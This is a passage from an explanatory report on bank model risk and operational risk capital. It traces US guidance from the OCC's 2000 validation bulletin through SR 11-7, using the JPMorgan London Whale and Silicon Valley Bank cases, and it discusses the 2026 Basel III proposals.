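The same proposal keeps internal models for market risk and encourages banks to use them. In *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Risk-Based Capital Proposals*, Hill (2026) pointed to a new test of whether those models work, which takes full effect after a three-year transition. No comparable test exists for estimates of a one-in-a-thousand-year operational loss.

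Hill, by then the FDIC's chairman, voted for the proposal but remained sceptical that regulators could measure operational risk accurately with a complex formula, and asked for comments on a simpler one. His doubt applies to the replacement as much as to the AMA, because a bank's business volume is easy to measure but is only a stand-in for the risk.

The FDIC's board approved the package unanimously, and the Federal Reserve's board approved it by 6 votes to 1, with Barr dissenting. Only banks in Categories I and II would have to use the new approach, though others could opt in. Clancy (2026) reported in *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges* that foreign banks' US operations could also stay out. No foreign bank's US holding company is currently in either category.

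The proposal had no start date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get money for the work. By June, banking and housing groups were asking for a start no earlier than 2028, Wolak (2026) reported in *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise the rules, EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, based on testimony by Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision.

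### Is capital the wrong tool?

Karen Petrou, a Washington consultant on bank regulation, has argued since the Basel II negotiations that capital is the wrong answer to operational risk. If a bank's payment system fails, its customers need a backup system, and more shareholder funding does not provide one. A capital charge may even make things worse if it takes money the bank would have spent on backups, insurance and better controls.

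The 2017 formula is quite exposed to this criticism. The business indicator excludes administrative expenses, including staff and information technology. A bank that doubles its spending on computer security therefore has the same capital requirement as before, unless the spending prevents losses and the bank's country uses the multiplier.

Defenders of an operational risk charge can answer that some businesses would otherwise need hardly any capital. A bank that looks after other people's investments makes few loans and takes few trading positions, but it can still lose a lot through fraud or error. The US agencies make this point in their proposal, as National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* notes. They estimate that the category "other banking services", which has no risk-weighted assets under the existing standardised approach, would have $144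 billion under the proposal, all for operational risk.

The two sides also tend to have different losses in mind. Petrou's argument is strongest for breakdowns and cyberattacks, where preparation can shorten the disruption and much of the harm falls on customers and never appears in the bank's accounts. It is weaker for penalties and settlements, which made up most of the largest losses that Sands and colleagues examined. Better conduct, not a spare data centre, would have prevented a fine for selling bad mortgages, but once a court or regulator has imposed the fine, the bank needs money to pay it.

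That is a fairly good argument for requiring some capital, but not for a finely graded charge. If capital is meant to absorb losses that controls failed to prevent, a rough amount based on size may work almost as well as a complicated formula. Supervisors then need other ways to make banks improve their controls. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*, the US proposal keeps one from the old rules by still requiring banks to have an operational risk function, independent of their business lines, that collects and reports loss data.

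Operational resilience rules go further. Under the UK's rules, a bank identifies the services whose interruption would do intolerable harm and sets the longest disruption it could accept for each, perhaps a day without payments. It then tests whether it could restore each service within that limit under severe but plausible scenarios. British banks had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their limits. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to test their computer systems, report serious incidents and manage their dependence on technology suppliers.

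Under these rules, a bank assumes, for example, that its main data centre is down and finds out how long recovery takes, without having to estimate how likely the failure is. An examiner can check the recovery time by watching the exercise, which is not possible for a 99.9% quantile. But somebody still has to decide which scenarios are severe enough, and a bank that passes every test may fail in a way that nobody tested.

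### Where modelling survives

Supervisors still use models of operational losses, but they have mostly moved them out of the minimum capital requirement and into processes where they can override the results.

Pillar 2 is one such place. Under a method the PRA published in 2015, its supervisors assessed a large bank's misconduct risk separately and looked at three estimates of its other operational risk. These were based on the bank's forecast of next year's losses, its losses over the past five years, and its scenarios, respectively. The supervisors then used judgement to set the requirement. A British bank's past losses can therefore still affect its capital even though the multiplier is 1. But outsiders cannot easily tell why one bank has a higher requirement than another, and the Basel Committee abolished the AMA mainly because its results were hard to compare across banks.

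In the United States, the stress test largely serves this purpose. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate every large bank's losses in a hypothetical severe recession, so no bank can lower its requirement by choosing a convenient distribution. A severe recession is also much closer to what banks have experienced than a one-in-a-thousand-year loss. However, an error in one of the Fed's models affects all the banks at once, and the banks cannot correct it.

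The Fed's models have drawn two familiar complaints, that the results are hard to understand and that they jump from year to year. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes meant to address both. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed will ask for public comment on its models and scenarios every year and average the results over two years. Averaging will halve the effect of a one-year jump in a bank's estimated losses on its requirement, but the effect will last twice as long.

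## 2000 to 2011: US supervisors write guidance on model risk without asking for a number

In May 2000, while the Basel Committee was working out a capital charge for operational risk, the OCC wrote to national banks about the computer models they used to price loans and derivatives and to estimate their exposures. Some of these models had never been properly checked. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000) reported several cases in which a wrong estimate, or too broad a reading of a model's results, had seriously hurt a bank's profits and reputation. In many more cases, a bank had escaped a large loss only by luck.

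### The bulletin of 2000

The OCC wanted banks to get an independent review of a model's logic, compare its results with those of other models, and compare its predictions with later events. These checks applied to the data and assumptions, the calculations, and the reports that managers read. For a simple spreadsheet, a second person could build the same model from scratch. If the two sets of results matched exactly, an error was unlikely, because both people would have had to make the same mistake.

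The OCC was also concerned about dishonesty. A trader can hide a loss by slightly changing a model's assumption about future interest-rate volatility, and senior managers will rarely notice. So the OCC advised banks to let only approved staff alter the code and to have every change independently reviewed. It had also found that managers often mistook a risk estimate for the most the bank could lose, when larger losses were plausible.

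The bulletin let banks weigh the cost of validation against its benefits, but warned that managing risk with unvalidated models could be an unsafe and unsound practice. At a 2006 OCC workshop, *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, the closing speaker presented validation as a process and not a pass-fail test. Comptroller John Dugan, the head of the agency, said in an OCC (2006) press release that examiners should make the final judgement on a bank's models, working closely with the agency's quantitative experts.

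### What the crisis showed about models

The crisis of 2007 to 2009 exposed a problem that validation in good times could easily miss. In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) compared six common methods of estimating value-at-risk, which here means the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. For each day, they divided the highest estimate by the lowest, so a ratio close to 1 meant that the methods agreed.

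The ratio for the S&P 500 share index averaged 1.76 from 1974 to 2012. During the recession of 2007 to 2009 it peaked at 6.7, compared with 6.9 for shares in JPMorgan Chase and 13.9 for shares in AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued. A bank holding AIG shares at that peak could have reported either of two figures, one almost fourteen times the other, and defended its choice by citing a method in common use.

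The methods differed in how much weight they gave to recent days and how likely they assumed extreme losses to be. These choices make little difference in calm markets. A bank that checked its model against another in 2006 might therefore have found that the two agreed, but learned little about how either would perform in 2008. Danielsson and colleagues suspected that crises are too rare for modellers to learn from. They also pointed out that the standard methods treat a crisis as an outside shock, although the reactions of traders and banks help to create it.

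The ratio measures disagreement, so it can't identify which estimate was wrong, and the four economists saw no obvious way to tell. They wrote in the summary of their working paper that market uncertainty caused the disagreement, but in the summary of the journal version, *Model risk of risk models* (2016), they wrote only that the two rise together.

### What SR 11-7 covers

The Federal Reserve and OCC issued SR 11-7 on 4 April 2011. They attributed it to "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years" and did not name the financial crisis, but some of their warnings closely fit what happened in the crisis. SR 11-7 notes that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times. It also warns that if a credit model misses a change in lending standards, the bank can make costly decisions before the model's performance visibly worsens.

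The new guidance replaced the 2000 bulletin and went beyond validation to cover how banks build, use and govern models (OCC, 2011). The FDIC adopted it only in June 2017 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

SR 11-7 defines a model broadly enough to include a method whose inputs are a loan officer's opinions, as long as it produces a quantitative estimate. The definition leaves out purely qualitative assessments, although the agencies wanted banks to control those rigorously too.

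Model risk can come from an error as simple as a computer dividing by 250 when it should divide by 225, an example in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). It can also come from an equally simple misuse of a sound model. For example, if a model correctly estimates the loss that a bank should exceed on one day in a hundred, a manager who mistakes this for the most the bank can lose may approve positions that ruin it when a larger loss occurs.

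The agencies also asked banks to consider the combined risk of all their models. A bank's models for mortgages, mortgage securities and home-equity loans might all depend on one forecast of house prices. If the forecast is wrong, all three models will be wrong, and comparing them with each other will not reveal the error.

### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on their incentives, competence and influence.

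A bank might estimate mortgage defaults from ten years in which house prices only rose, then ask an employee to review the model. If her bonus depends on how many mortgages the bank sells, she may see the problem and have the rank to stop the model, but lack the incentive because she'll earn more by approving it. The Federal Reserve and OCC also thought that a model's users were unreliable critics, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

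A reviewer with no stake in mortgages may still lack competence. He may confirm that the documents are complete and the code runs, but never ask what would happen if house prices fell. A third reviewer may find the flaw and report it but lack influence, so the head of mortgage lending, who outranks her, keeps using the model. The agencies therefore wanted reviewers to have explicit authority to challenge developers, and to report to someone senior enough to get problems fixed.

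The agencies said that reviewers' independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", such as the problems reviewers found and what managers did about them, so an organisation chart alone could not prove it. They suggested that a bank could demonstrate its reviewers' influence by citing cases in which it had changed a model after validation. This evidence is useful, but an examiner who finds few such cases still has to decide whether the reviewers are timid or the models are good.

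### How validation works

Validators first assess whether a model is conceptually sound. They examine its theory and assumptions, compare it with alternatives, and check whether the data represent the bank's own customers or markets. They also change the inputs slightly, because an unexpectedly large change in the results can mean the model is unstable. Many operational risk models would have done badly on this test. In the earlier example of a medium-sized bank, changing σ by one standard error multiplied or divided the capital figure by about 2.5.

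If validators find serious flaws, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight limits until it has fixed the flaws. The agencies allowed a bank to use a model that it had too little data to validate beforehand, provided that it told the model's users and senior managers and relied on other controls to make up for the uncertainty.

Ongoing monitoring begins when the model goes into use. The bank checks the model's data and code, compares its results with a benchmark, and studies overrides, which are cases where staff disregard or alter its results. Suppose a credit model rejects 1,000 applicants and loan officers lend to 200 of them anyway. If those borrowers default no more often than the ones the model approved, the officers probably know something that the model leaves out, and the bank should consider revising it. The agencies wanted banks to review every model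 at least once a year.

Validators also compare the model's estimates with what happened, which the agencies called outcomes analysis. The right comparison depends on how the bank uses the model. A model might predict default rates of 1%, 2% and 4% for three groups of borrowers whose actual rates turn out to be 3%, 6% and 12%. It ranked the groups correctly, so the bank can use it to help choose between applicants. But if the bank uses the same model to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans, it will set aside only a third of what it needs.

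Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that compares forecasts with results from a period the modellers did not use to build the model. The agencies say that good performance on data set aside during development is not a substitute for back-testing.

### A back-test that works, and one that cannot

The Basel Committee had designed a back-test for market risk in 1996, when it first let banks use their own models for that risk. Each day, the bank's model produces a loss limit that the next day's trading should exceed only 1% of the time. If the bank loses more than the limit, it records a breach. In a year of about 250 trading days, a correct limit should produce

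250 × 0.01 = 2.5 breaches

on average. If each day is independent of the others, the probability of exactly k breaches is

Pr(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Committee used these probabilities to divide the results into three zones. The bank's capital requirement is a multiple of its estimated loss, and the multiplier rises with the number of breaches.

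| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Probability if the limit is correct | Probability if losses exceed it on 3% of days | Probability if losses exceed it on 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.025% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

A bank with a correct limit has about one chance in 4,000 of ten or more breaches, compared with about four chances in five for a bank that exceeds its limit on 5% of days. Ten breaches are therefore strong evidence against the model, and the Committee wanted the multiplier to rise automatically in all but the most extraordinary cases. One such case might be a sudden market change that causes ten breaches within a few weeks, because the calculation assumes that days are independent and these breaches share a single cause.

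The test is less good at catching smaller errors. If losses exceed the limit on 3% of days instead of 1%, the bank still has about one chance in eight of a green result. Such a limit is about a fifth too low if trading results are normally distributed. A yellow result can come from a good or a bad model, so the Committee put the burden on the bank to show that its model was sound. It accepted these weaknesses because it preferred an imperfect test to a standard based purely on judgement.

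The higher multiplier amounts to a capital charge for model risk. Supervisors could set one here because they get 250 results a year.

An annual figure produces one result a year. Over 250 years, a bank with a correct 99.9% quantile should expect a quarter of a breach, and it would need 2,500 years to expect the same 2.5 breaches that a trading desk sees in one. Suppose the bank's figure is much too low, so that losses exceed it once in a hundred years instead of once in a thousand. The bank would have to wait 298 years for a 95% chance of seeing even one breach:

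1 − 0.99^298 ≈ 0.95

That breach would still not prove the bank's figure wrong, because a bank with a correct figure has a 26% chance of at least one breach in the same period.

Combining the records of a hundred banks would produce 300 annual results in three years. But each bank using the AMA had its own model, so the test would not show which models were wrong. The results would not be independent either, since the same wave of lawsuits can hit many banks at once.

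Supervisors had seen this difficulty before Basel II. The Basel Committee's *Credit Risk Modelling* (1999) observed that credit risk models usually look a year or more ahead and use higher confidence levels than market risk models. Testing credit risk models to a similar standard would therefore take "an impractical number of years of data".

In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC still asked banks to back-test models with long horizons. In the meantime, banks were to check results over shorter periods and look for early warnings of poor performance. This could help with a ten-year forecast of mortgage defaults, where late payments show up in the first months. It helps much less with the 99.9% quantile of operational losses. A bank can check each month whether it correctly predicted the number of small processing errors, but these errors have almost no effect on the quantile.

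### Who is responsible for a model

The agencies made the board of directors ultimately responsible for model risk but expected it to delegate the work to senior management. The board or its delegates should approve the bank's policies every year, and directors should make sure that the level of model risk is within their tolerance. Checking the level against a tolerance is hard without a unit of measurement. A board can count overdue validations or unresolved findings, but neither count measures how much harm the bank's models could do.

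Below the board, each model has an owner in the business that uses it, who is accountable for its performance. Separate control staff manage the validation and can restrict the model's use. They may let a business use a model temporarily before the usual validation, but only under controls such as a deadline for completing it.

The bank should also keep an inventory of all models that it uses, is developing or has recently retired. The inventory records each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions and validation dates, and the people responsible for it. These records can help the bank notice that several models depend on the same source. Documentation should be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and where it may fail. The agencies admitted that developers who know a model well may not see the value of writing this down, and suggested that banks give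 them an incentive to do so.

Internal auditors then check whether the whole system works, including whether the inventory is complete, validations happen on time, and the validators have the skill and standing to report problems. The agencies did not want the auditors to repeat the validators' work, and said that an auditor who had helped validate models should not assess the overall system.

Models from outside suppliers need the same scrutiny, although the supplier may keep the code secret. The OCC had already rejected the idea that a commercial model needs no checking because it has "met the market test", since banks often found material errors when they did check such models. Under SR 11-7, a bank should ask the supplier for evidence of how it built and tested the model, and for a clear account of the model's limits. If the bank can't inspect the code, it can change the inputs to see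 how the results respond, compare the results with another model's, and track how well the model predicts the bank's own outcomes. The bank should also plan for the supplier withdrawing the model or going out of business.

### Conservatism and extra capital

A bank that doubts a model can choose more pessimistic inputs, adjust the results or rely on them less. The Federal Reserve and OCC thought these responses were generally prudent, but they warned that an adjustment may be less conservative than it looks. For example, picking an extreme point on a distribution may not protect a bank that has estimated the distribution wrongly.

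The medium-sized bank from the earlier example, whose true σ is 2.5, illustrates this. If the bank estimates σ at 2.0, its one-in-a-thousand-year loss comes out at about €0.3 billion instead of €1.8 billion. It might try to be cautious by using the one-in-ten-thousand-year loss instead. The single-loss approximation then gives

K ≈ exp(12 + 2.0 × 4.26) ≈ €0.8 billion

which is still less than half of what the original standard requires.

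For this reason, the agencies expected a bank that called its results conservative to define and measure the conservatism. They said banks "may choose" to hold extra capital against losses from model risk, but did not require it or suggest how to calculate it. They also worried that a bank might use conservatism as an excuse not to improve a poor model, or that managers might discount results they knew were inflated.

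### Academic attempts to measure model risk

Economists and mathematicians have tried to put a number on model risk, mostly by measuring how far plausible models disagree. Rama Cont applied this idea to options in *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments* (2006). Options are contracts whose value depends on the future price of something else, such as a share. Banks can look up the market price of common options but have to use a model to value unusual ones. In 1997, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced a loss of $83 million caused by a model that had overvalued a portfolio of interest-rate derivatives.

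Cont starts with a set of models that all reproduce the market prices of common options. He then uses each of them to value the unusual option X, and takes the range:

model uncertainty of X = highest value − lowest value

In one example, Cont uses two models of a share's price. In one, the price can jump, while in the other it moves continuously but its volatility changes. Both value an ordinary option at 3.54. He then considers an option that becomes worthless if the share price reaches a set level. One model values it at 2.73 and the other at 1.63, so the model uncertainty is 1.10, or 40% of the higher value. A bank cannot use the prices of ordinary options to choose between the two models.

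An alternative is to average the models, weighting each by the probability that it is right. Cont thought this asked too much of users, who have little experience assigning such probabilities. His range doesn't require them, but it depends on which models are included. Adding a model can widen the range but never narrow it, so a bank that wanted a low figure could leave out the models whose results differed most from the rest. Cont acknowledged that the choice of models mattered, but considered it less of a problem for options, where the market had largely settled on a few standard models. His method also needs market prices to compare the models against, and nothing similar exists for a model used to decide who gets a mortgage.

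The ratio that Danielsson and colleagues used for value-at-risk doesn't need such prices, but it too depends on which models are chosen. It would be close to 1 if all six methods were wrong in the same way. Danielsson and colleagues found the ratio useful for testing a proposed rule. In 2013, the Basel Committee suggested replacing value-at-risk with another measure and estimating it from overlapping ten-day periods. Under the proposal, the average ratio for the S&P 500 rose from 1.76 to 2.63, mainly because of the overlapping periods. A regulator could use such a result to fix a rule before adopting it, without asking any bank for a model risk figure.

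The Federal Reserve and OCC did not explain in SR 11-7 why they had not built on this kind of research. One likely reason is that little of it was ready. Three years after the agencies told banks to assess the magnitude of model risk, *Risk models-at-risk* (Boucher, Danielsson and colleagues, 2014) found that there was still no accepted way to compute it. The paper proposed adjusting risk forecasts according to how well past forecasts had performed, but banks lack the record of results needed to do this for a one-in-a-thousand-year loss.

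The measures also leave out much of what the agencies meant by model risk. A range of estimates does not show whether a manager is using a sound model for the wrong purpose. If supervisors had based a capital requirement on such a range, a bank could have lowered its requirement by choosing models whose estimates were close together. US supervisors were already struggling with a similar problem under the AMA.

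## 2012 to 2025: what happened at banks working under SR 11-7

Nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty model that had been through an independent review. The unit that used the model lost more than $6 billion in 2012. JPMorgan already had many of the arrangements the Federal Reserve and OCC had asked for, so the case gives some idea of how much those arrangements could achieve.

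### The London Whale

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, held credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The positions were so large that rivals called the trader behind them the "London Whale".

In January 2012, these positions pushed the bank's value-at-risk above its limit. JPMorgan calculated value-at-risk at the 95% level, meaning the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 20. The bank temporarily raised the limit because the office was about to adopt a new model that produced lower figures, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012). The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later found that the new model had cut the office's reported value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million.

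The bank kept the limits it had set under the old model. The office could then take more risk without exceeding them, as the OCC's *Consent Order* (2013) describes. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, according to the Senate subcommittee.

An error in a spreadsheet formula made the model's figures too low, a problem that Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) called very common. The model needed to know how much the default rates implied by market prices moved from day to day, relative to their average level:

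relative change = (new rate − old rate) ÷ average of the two rates

The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result. If a rate rose from 1.00% to 1.10%, the correct result was 0.10 ÷ 1.05, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.10 ÷ 2.10, or 4.8%. JPMorgan's management task force, which investigated the losses, could not tell exactly how much this lowered the value-at-risk because it did not know whether the error affected every instrument.

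### Why the review missed the error

The bank's Model Review Group was independent of the traders and had to approve the model before the office could use it. The task force's January 2013 report describes a poor review. The man who built the model had never built a value-at-risk model before and had little support. Staff ran it by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. The reviewers knew this but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did.

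The reviewers also relied mainly on the office's own tests. They did not compare the new model's results with the old model's, because they assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. The office had pressed them to finish by the end of January, and the task force thought the reviewers might have overlooked flaws as a result.

So JPMorgan had a policy, an independent review and a list of required fixes, but no effective challenge. The reviewers had no obvious stake in the trades and saw at least one of the weaknesses, but they did not test the model thoroughly or make sure the office fixed what they had found. A second person rebuilding the spreadsheet from scratch, as the OCC had suggested in 2000 for simple models, would probably have found the formula error.

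Back-testing could have found it too, but perhaps not in time. If trading results follow a bell curve and the value-at-risk is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in 20. A quarter has about 60 trading days, so there would be about 12 breaches instead of three, a clear signal by the standards of operational risk. But JPMorgan built up its disastrous position in that same quarter.

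A correct figure might not have stopped the trading. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels from January to April 2012, and managers often responded by questioning the measure or raising the limit. But the value-at-risk breach did reach the bank's most senior managers, and the new model removed their reason to keep asking about it. In May, JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

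### What supervisors did before and after

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised JPMorgan's parent company, had noticed risks in the chief investment office years earlier. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General found in *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014) that the New York Fed had planned to examine the investment office's trading in 2008 and its risk management in 2010. Another Federal Reserve team recommended a full examination in 2009. The New York Fed did none of these examinations because it was short of staff, planned its work poorly and lost much of its knowledge of the investment office when it reorganised its team in 2011. It also failed to discuss its concerns with the OCC, which supervised the bank itself.

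The inspector general could not say whether any of these examinations would have found the weaknesses that led to the losses. All three would have taken place before the new model existed. But guidance that relies on examiners' judgement needs examiners with the time to look and the knowledge to understand what they find. The inspector general recommended that the New York Fed assess whether it needed more experts in market risk and modelling.

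In January 2013 the OCC found that JPMorgan's model risk management was inadequate for some of its market risk models and that the bank had engaged in unsafe or unsound practices. American Banker's *Are Regulatory Orders Against JPMorgan Just a Slap on the Wrist* quotes the Federal Reserve as finding deficiencies in how the bank oversaw the validation of its chief investment office's models. The OCC's order was much more detailed than SR 11-7. For example, JPMorgan had to rank by risk the spreadsheets it used to check valuations, and have someone other than their developers and users test them.

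JPMorgan's directors also recommended regular reports to the board's risk committee on significant model risk and model approvals, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013). They wanted the board to tell management clearly what standing and independence it expected risk staff to have. The board halved the chief executive's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million.

The losses never threatened JPMorgan's solvency, even though its controls had failed. The bank still earned $21.3 billion in 2012 and ended the year with about $160 billion of capital to absorb losses. But JPMorgan was unusually large and profitable. A loss of the same size would have used up more than a third of the equity of Silicon Valley Bank, where a misleading model also hid a growing risk.

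### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to take out another $100 billion the next day. California's bank regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

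The bank had measured its interest rate risk with a model that depended on how long depositors would leave their money. A deposit that pays little interest becomes more valuable to a bank when market rates rise, provided the customer doesn't withdraw it. This gain offsets part of the loss on the bank's bonds. The usual measure is duration, which is roughly the percentage by which something's value changes when interest rates change by one percentage point. The effect of higher rates on the value of a bank's equity is then approximately

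loss = (asset duration × assets − deposit duration × deposits) × rise in rates

Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets with a duration of four years, $180 billion of deposits and $20 billion of equity, and rates rise by two percentage points. The loss depends heavily on the duration it assumes for its deposits:

| Assumed deposit duration | Estimated loss | Share of equity lost |
|---|---|---|
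| 4 years | $1.6 billion | 8% |
| 3 years | $5.2 billion | 26% |
| 2 years | $8.8 billion | 44% |
| None (depositors leave at once) | $16.0 billion | 80% |

In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank changed its model to assume that its deposits had a longer duration. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure found the change poorly supported. Much of the money had arrived recently, so the bank had little history showing how long it would stay, and rising rates usually make depositors leave sooner. The change made the bank look safer without changing its bonds or its depositors.

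The bank also changed its assumptions about liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, after failing its own stress tests. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concludes that in both cases the bank reduced the measured risk instead of fully addressing the risk itself. JPMorgan's office had similarly adopted a more favourable model after breaching a limit. Silicon Valley Bank's managers also removed hedges that would have protected it from rising rates, because they were more worried about short-term profits and a fall in rates.

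### What examiners saw and when they acted

In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022, when they described the bank's interest rate simulations as unreliable. They also planned to lower its rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they had finished doing so. Until 2021, they had rated its management satisfactory and its liquidity strong.

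The Federal Reserve blamed a "too deliberative" supervisory approach, in which staff kept gathering evidence until they all agreed. It also blamed a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and a change in its own policy that put more of the burden of proof on supervisors. Staff had become reluctant to escalate problems.

Kupiec (2023), an economist who testified to the Senate after the bank failed, disagreed and said the law had nothing to do with the failure. He also thought the danger was obvious from the bank's regular regulatory filings, without its stress tests or any other complicated model. At the end of 2022, the bank's accounts showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and only about $16 billion of equity.

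Kupiec's point makes the failure look even worse for supervisors, because they could have checked the bank's model against a simple sum. But it also means the case is only partly about model risk. Better validation might have stopped managers from relying on the deposit assumption, but examiners who already knew about the problem would still have had to make the bank act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 supervisory warnings outstanding when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to CCUL, a credit union trade group that summarised the Federal Reserve's full report.

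### Did SR 11-7 improve banks' models?

These two cases show that a bank could misuse a model while SR 11-7 was in force, but not how often the guidance prevented something worse. There seems to be no published study that isolates the guidance's effect on banks' losses or on the accuracy of their models.

Such a study would be hard. If validators stop a bank from using a bad model, the loss never happens and nobody outside the bank hears about it. Losses from the flaws they miss look like ordinary bad loans or trades. Banks keep their validation reports private, and examiners' findings are confidential by law. Even with a complete record of findings, a rise in their number could mean either that models had become worse or that examiners had become stricter.

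A comparison group is also hard to find. The Federal Reserve and OCC issued the guidance to all their banks on the same day, soon after a crisis that had already given those banks reasons to improve their models. The FDIC's banks came under the guidance in 2017, six years after the others, so researchers with access to examination records might be able to compare how loan models at similar banks performed before and after that date. But the FDIC mostly supervises smaller banks, which use fewer complex models, so a good result for them might not apply to JPMorgan.

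The annual stress tests provide some indirect evidence of SR 11-7's effect. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan to pay more to its shareholders, partly because the bank could not adequately project its revenue and losses in a severe recession for important parts of its international business. Citigroup had failed to fix some problems that supervisors had already raised. After three years, SR 11-7 had not been enough to produce models that satisfied the Federal Reserve at one of the country's largest banks. Citigroup passed the following year. The threat to its shareholder payments probably got more of the bank's attention than the guidance did, although one bank's experience is not enough to separate the two effects.

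Better validation also has limits where data are scarce. A good validator could have pointed out the ridge in the operational loss data that Ames and colleagues examined, but could not have said which point on it was right.

### Paperwork, standing and cost

Many bankers complained that validation had become an exercise in producing documents. Examiners can easily see whether a report is missing or late, but they need expertise and time to judge whether its author asked the right questions. A bank that wants to avoid criticism may therefore put more effort into completing its files than into testing its most important models. JPMorgan's review of the value-at-risk model, for example, took place but did not achieve its purpose.

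Documents still have some value. The task force could reconstruct what had gone wrong at JPMorgan partly because the reviewers had written down the fixes they wanted. Such a record also lets an auditor or examiner check later whether anyone made those fixes. It would have been more useful if the bank had automatically suspended its approval of the model when the office missed the deadline for the fixes.

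Critics also doubted that validators could stand up to the people who made the bank's money. The Federal Reserve and OCC had asked for reviewers with influence, but their recommendation could not itself provide that influence. The changes at JPMorgan went further by involving the board in decisions about risk staff. For example, managers would now need the approval of the board's risk committee to hire or dismiss the chief risk officer. That protects the chief risk officer better than it protects a junior reviewer who has to tell a trading desk that its model isn't ready.

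Smaller banks had a different complaint. A bank with a few billion dollars of assets typically buys its models from suppliers and may have no staff who can validate them. If so, it has to hire a consultant, sometimes to check the same commercial product that consultants are checking at dozens of other banks. SR 11-7 allowed simpler arrangements at smaller banks, and the FDIC mostly exempted those with less than $1 billion of assets, but bankers said examiners expected much the same from all banks.

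The agencies accepted part of this criticism. In April 2021 they clarified that banks did not have to treat every system for detecting money laundering as a model, and that the guidance did not require a particular validation schedule for such systems. In October 2025 the OCC told banks with up to $30 billion of assets that they did not need to validate every model annually. It also said its examiners would not criticise such a bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated its models, if its choices were reasonable given its risks.

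### Guidance that banks treated as a rule

Banks disputed SR 11-7's legal authority as well as its cost. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and respond to them before it becomes binding, but they can issue guidance without these steps. Banks argued that SR 11-7 bound them in practice, because an examiner could cite a departure from it in a "matter requiring attention", which the bank then had to correct. Banks could appeal, but few wanted to fight an agency whose permission they might need for a merger.

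In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that guidance on loans to heavily indebted companies counted as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The agencies that issued it should therefore have submitted it to Congress, which can overturn rules. The decision strengthened the general complaint that agencies were issuing rules and calling them guidance, though it did not concern SR 11-7.

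The agencies responded in September 2018 with a joint statement that guidance does not have the force of law. Two trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, petitioned them two months later to put this into a binding regulation. The agencies did so in early 2021 and promised that examiners would not criticise a bank for failing to comply with guidance.

The trade groups had also wanted the agencies to allow "matters requiring attention" only for violations of law. The agencies refused because they thought examiners should be able to raise unsafe practices before they caused serious harm. Examiners could also still use guidance to give examples of good practice. An examiner could therefore no longer write "the bank did not validate this model as SR 11-7 requires", but could still object that the bank was relying on an unvalidated model to manage a large risk.

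The second version requires the examiner to explain why the missing validation matters, which should discourage criticism of trivial gaps. But it also takes more work, and model risk can be difficult to demonstrate in advance. An examiner who visited JPMorgan in January 2012 could have shown that staff were copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, but not that this would contribute to a $6 billion loss. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners waited even though they had much better evidence.

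### Britain and Canada write their own versions

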